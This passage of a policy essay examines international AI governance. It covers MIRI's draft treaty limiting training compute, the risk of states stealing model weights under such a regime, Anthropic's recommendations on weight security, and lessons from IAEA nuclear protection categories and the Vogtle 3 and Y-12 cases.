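By late 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI but had not agreed on a condition for training. In September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump afterward spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details.

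### A draft treaty that restricts training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, with commentary. The treaty centers on the United States and China and includes limits on compute. It aims to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

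To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. It could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and each country's inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it started.

The treaty's articles on training and chips do not set a security level for weights or list weak security as a reason to refuse a training run. The articles do protect training data. Inspectors would see it under supervision, with logged access and safeguards against copying, and could not take away data or storage devices. The technical body that monitors runs would have to maintain "robust security practices", but it could also require developers to provide model checkpoints, including the final one. That could create another copy of the weights in an organization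 that both rival governments help to run. Inspectors could avoid this by testing checkpoints inside the developer's facility, as the draft already allows them to do with data.

Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. For the most sensitive data centers, they would allow fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated checks.

Some existing models could still be worth stealing under the treaty. Companies could continue to run them, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 were already above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so new models would probably be weaker than many existing ones. Anyone can download some of the models above the limit, but the others might become more attractive to thieves. A stolen model normally loses its lead within months because other developers catch up,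 but if nobody were allowed to train a better one, the lead could last for years.

The treaty would also make secret training much easier to detect than the use of stolen weights. Its monitoring covers any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 of these chips would take about two years, so exempting small clusters is a reasonable concession to hobbyists and small companies. However, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte model in RAND's example of a limit on outgoing data. A state that stole such a model could run it on hardware it never had to declare. One small cluster could do only limited work, but that might be enough to find software flaws or help a small team of weapons scientists.

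A treaty of this kind therefore needs to require security for existing models as well as new ones. Otherwise, a government could comply with every limit on training and still get a dangerous model by stealing one.

### Should parties guard against each other?

If the United States and China both joined an agreement, each would have to decide whether to protect its developers' weights from the other. That protection would require SL5, which may be years away. Without it, each country would be relying on the other's intelligence service not to steal valuable weights that it might be able to take unnoticed.

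Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of models that can automate research defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime. Those inside the regime would "not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The policy refers to "actors", which could mean companies as well as states.

Developers might need less weight security if the countries most able to steal models enforced the same rules on their use. Suppose a Chinese developer steals an American model, and both countries enforce the same limits on training and the same misuse safeguards. The thief would be barred from using the model to train a forbidden successor or offering it to the public without safeguards. The American company would lose money and perhaps its lead, but the theft would not make a catastrophe much more likely. If the strongest attackers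 were all bound by these rules, developers could concentrate on weaker ones and might manage with SL4 or even SL3. This may partly explain why Anthropic recommends only about SL4 for such capable models.

Everything then depends on whether the regime is credible, and the most obvious threat is cheating. A government could respect the rules in public while its intelligence service secretly ran a stolen model with the safeguards removed. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, and they do not know how difficult verifying use would be. A regime that can monitor only training should not count as credible for this purpose, because a party with stolen weights can skip training.

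The risk also grows with the number of members. If ten parties each had a 3 percent chance per year of starting a secret program, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one would do so in a given year. These figures are invented, but they show that a regime can contain a violator even when most of its members comply.

Countries outside the agreement pose a different problem. Under Anthropic's proposal, the strongest outsider determines the required security level, so the benefit depends on who joins. An agency without China, which Belfield thinks more likely, would barely reduce the security required of American developers. Even if China joined, it might protect a stolen copy of a model less well than the developer protects the original, and a country outside the agreement could steal that copy. Inspectors could hardly check the copy's security if China denied having it. The Treaty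 on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), on which many of these proposals draw, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea acquired them after signing and then leaving.

A party that had stolen weights could leave and start using them openly the next day. Scher and colleagues worry that a country with plenty of chips could similarly leave and quickly train a forbidden model, so they would let the treaty's governing council limit chip production. A country with stolen weights could act even faster because it could skip the training. If a regime had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of a collapse within five years would be 23 percent, and some SL5 measures could take much of those five years to build.

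Developers inside an agreement should therefore keep the protections that take longest to build, such as shielded facilities and secure chips, even if they relax some daily restrictions. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to switch to full SL5 within six months. A treaty could give them that time by requiring any country that wants to leave to give at least six months' notice, although a country planning to use stolen weights might not comply.

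A more cautious version of Anthropic's idea would assume that members attempt theft less often, rather than not at all. A developer that expected ten attempts instead of 50 could accept about five times the chance of success per attempt for the same total risk, which would make its security target easier to meet. Only a regime with a long record of catching violations would justify more trust.

### How nuclear rules grade protection

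A gate for AI needs to specify how much security each model requires, and nuclear regulators have done something similar for more than 50 years. The IAEA first issued recommendations on guarding nuclear material in 1972. The current version, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), advises governments on how to prevent theft and sabotage. It is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/225.

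The recommendations sort material into three categories by how useful it would be to someone building a bomb, and Category I requires the strictest protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the thresholds in its *Appendix M to Part 110*. The table gives them for unirradiated material, and the uranium figures count only uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction.

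| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above its natural level but below 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |

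Six kilograms of uranium-235 therefore falls in Category I if the uranium is highly enriched, in Category III if it is enriched to 15 percent, and below all three categories if it is enriched to 5 percent. The NRC applies the same Category I thresholds within the United States, 2 kilograms of plutonium and 5 kilograms of uranium-235, according to its *Safeguard Categories of SNM*.

Two features of this system would improve the AI policies discussed so far. First, the categories depend on measurable properties, so an operator and an inspector can hardly disagree about which one applies, while Google's threshold for AI that "substantially" speeds up research leaves much more room for argument. Second, under the nuclear recommendations, the state assesses the threat and can define the attackers that a facility must be able to resist (the "design basis threat"), a choice the EU code leaves largely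 to the developer.

The nuclear system is weaker as a precedent for international enforcement. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, notes that the IAEA's recommendations do not bind its members, because governments regard nuclear security as their own responsibility. Some countries have made them binding through national regulations or agreements with each other. Many regulators say their countries follow the spirit of the text but not every word. The IAEA's compulsory inspections mainly check that governments have not diverted material to weapons. An AI agency that could require a certain level of weight security would therefore have more power over protection against theft than the IAEA has.

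The recommendations also change slowly. In 2024, after a review that began in 2019, the IAEA's members decided to revise the 2011 text, which mentions cyberattacks in only two places. All of them must agree to any change, and Lackner thinks the new version has to remain usable for at least ten years. She favors modest changes because countries take a long time to adopt ambitious ones. Some agreements cite a particular revision, so later improvements do not automatically apply to them. An AI agreement could avoid this by always citing the latest version, but its members would then have to accept requirements they had not yet seen.

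### Vogtle 3 and Y-12

The United States also has a nuclear approval step that resembles approval for a training run. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the operator of Vogtle 3, a new reactor in Georgia, to load fuel after finding that the plant had met the acceptance criteria in its license. The license had specified the necessary inspections, tests and analyses years earlier, and the operator could change them during construction only if the NRC approved a license amendment. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own criteria for restarting training in August 2026 while its largest run was waiting.

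This approach would suit weight security well because a developer's buildings, access controls and limits on outgoing data exist before the run starts, so a reviewer can test them against criteria from an earlier approval. It would suit misuse safeguards less well because a new model's abilities become clear only with training, whereas engineers know what a reactor should do before they load the fuel. Permission to start a run therefore could not replace a later decision about using the model.

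Protections can meet the criteria on paper and still fail, as the US government learned at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 2012 a small group of peace activists, including an elderly nun, cut through the fences and reached the outside of the storage building. They had no inside help and did not intend to steal anything. Some cameras were broken, and guards responded poorly to the alarms. Investigators soon discovered that guards had received a test of their knowledge before they were due to take it.

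An inspector with a checklist would have found fences, cameras, alarms and armed guards at Y-12. The leaked test is more troubling for an AI gate, because reviewers would rely on such tests to find what a checklist misses. A developer whose training run depends on the result has at least as strong a reason as anyone at Y-12 to see the test in advance. Reviewers should choose the time and method of some test attacks without telling the developer's security team, and should keep the test requests for misuse safeguards from the people who train those safeguards. They also need to know that the equipment works on ordinary days, which is a reason to collect evidence continuously.

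The case also shows that a simple failure can be enough to judge a site's security. If amateurs can reach the building, a foreign intelligence service could too, so inspectors don't need to assess that threat separately.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The nuclear comparison works best for the production of large models. Belfield likens training to uranium enrichment because both depend on specialized equipment that few companies can make. Each of the sensitive dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. The largest training runs also need conspicuous data centers. By 2030 one run could require 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors could count chips and watch these sites much as they watch enrichment plants. Belfield warns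 that this advantage would shrink if better methods or training across many small sites made large clusters unnecessary.

The nuclear comparison is much weaker for theft, because copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched. An accurate inventory will eventually show that plutonium is missing, but it would not reveal a copied file. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to keep track of nuclear material, but a seal on a server would stay intact if someone copied the weights over the network. Inspectors of AI developers would have to rely on records of access and outgoing data, which a skilled intruder may have altered. Police can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, whereas nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

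The nuclear categories treat 100 grams of plutonium as less dangerous than 2 kilograms because a bomb needs a certain amount. Quantity matters little for model weights because a thief who steals one copy can make more. A grading system for AI should therefore depend on what the model can do, with training compute as a temporary substitute until someone can test it.

Such a system would need constant revision. Plutonium is as useful to a bomb maker today as it was when the IAEA published its current table in 2011, but AI training methods improve so quickly that a table of fixed compute thresholds would soon place dangerous new models in its lowest category. It would also still require strict protection for old models after equally capable ones were free to download.

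The draft treaty's ban on research into better methods might slow these changes, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue. They would let the head of the technical body change the compute thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would last beyond 30 days only if the United States and China both agreed. This would be far quicker than revising the IAEA's recommendations. However, either government could make the change lapse by objecting, and the country with the more capable developers would often have a reason to object.
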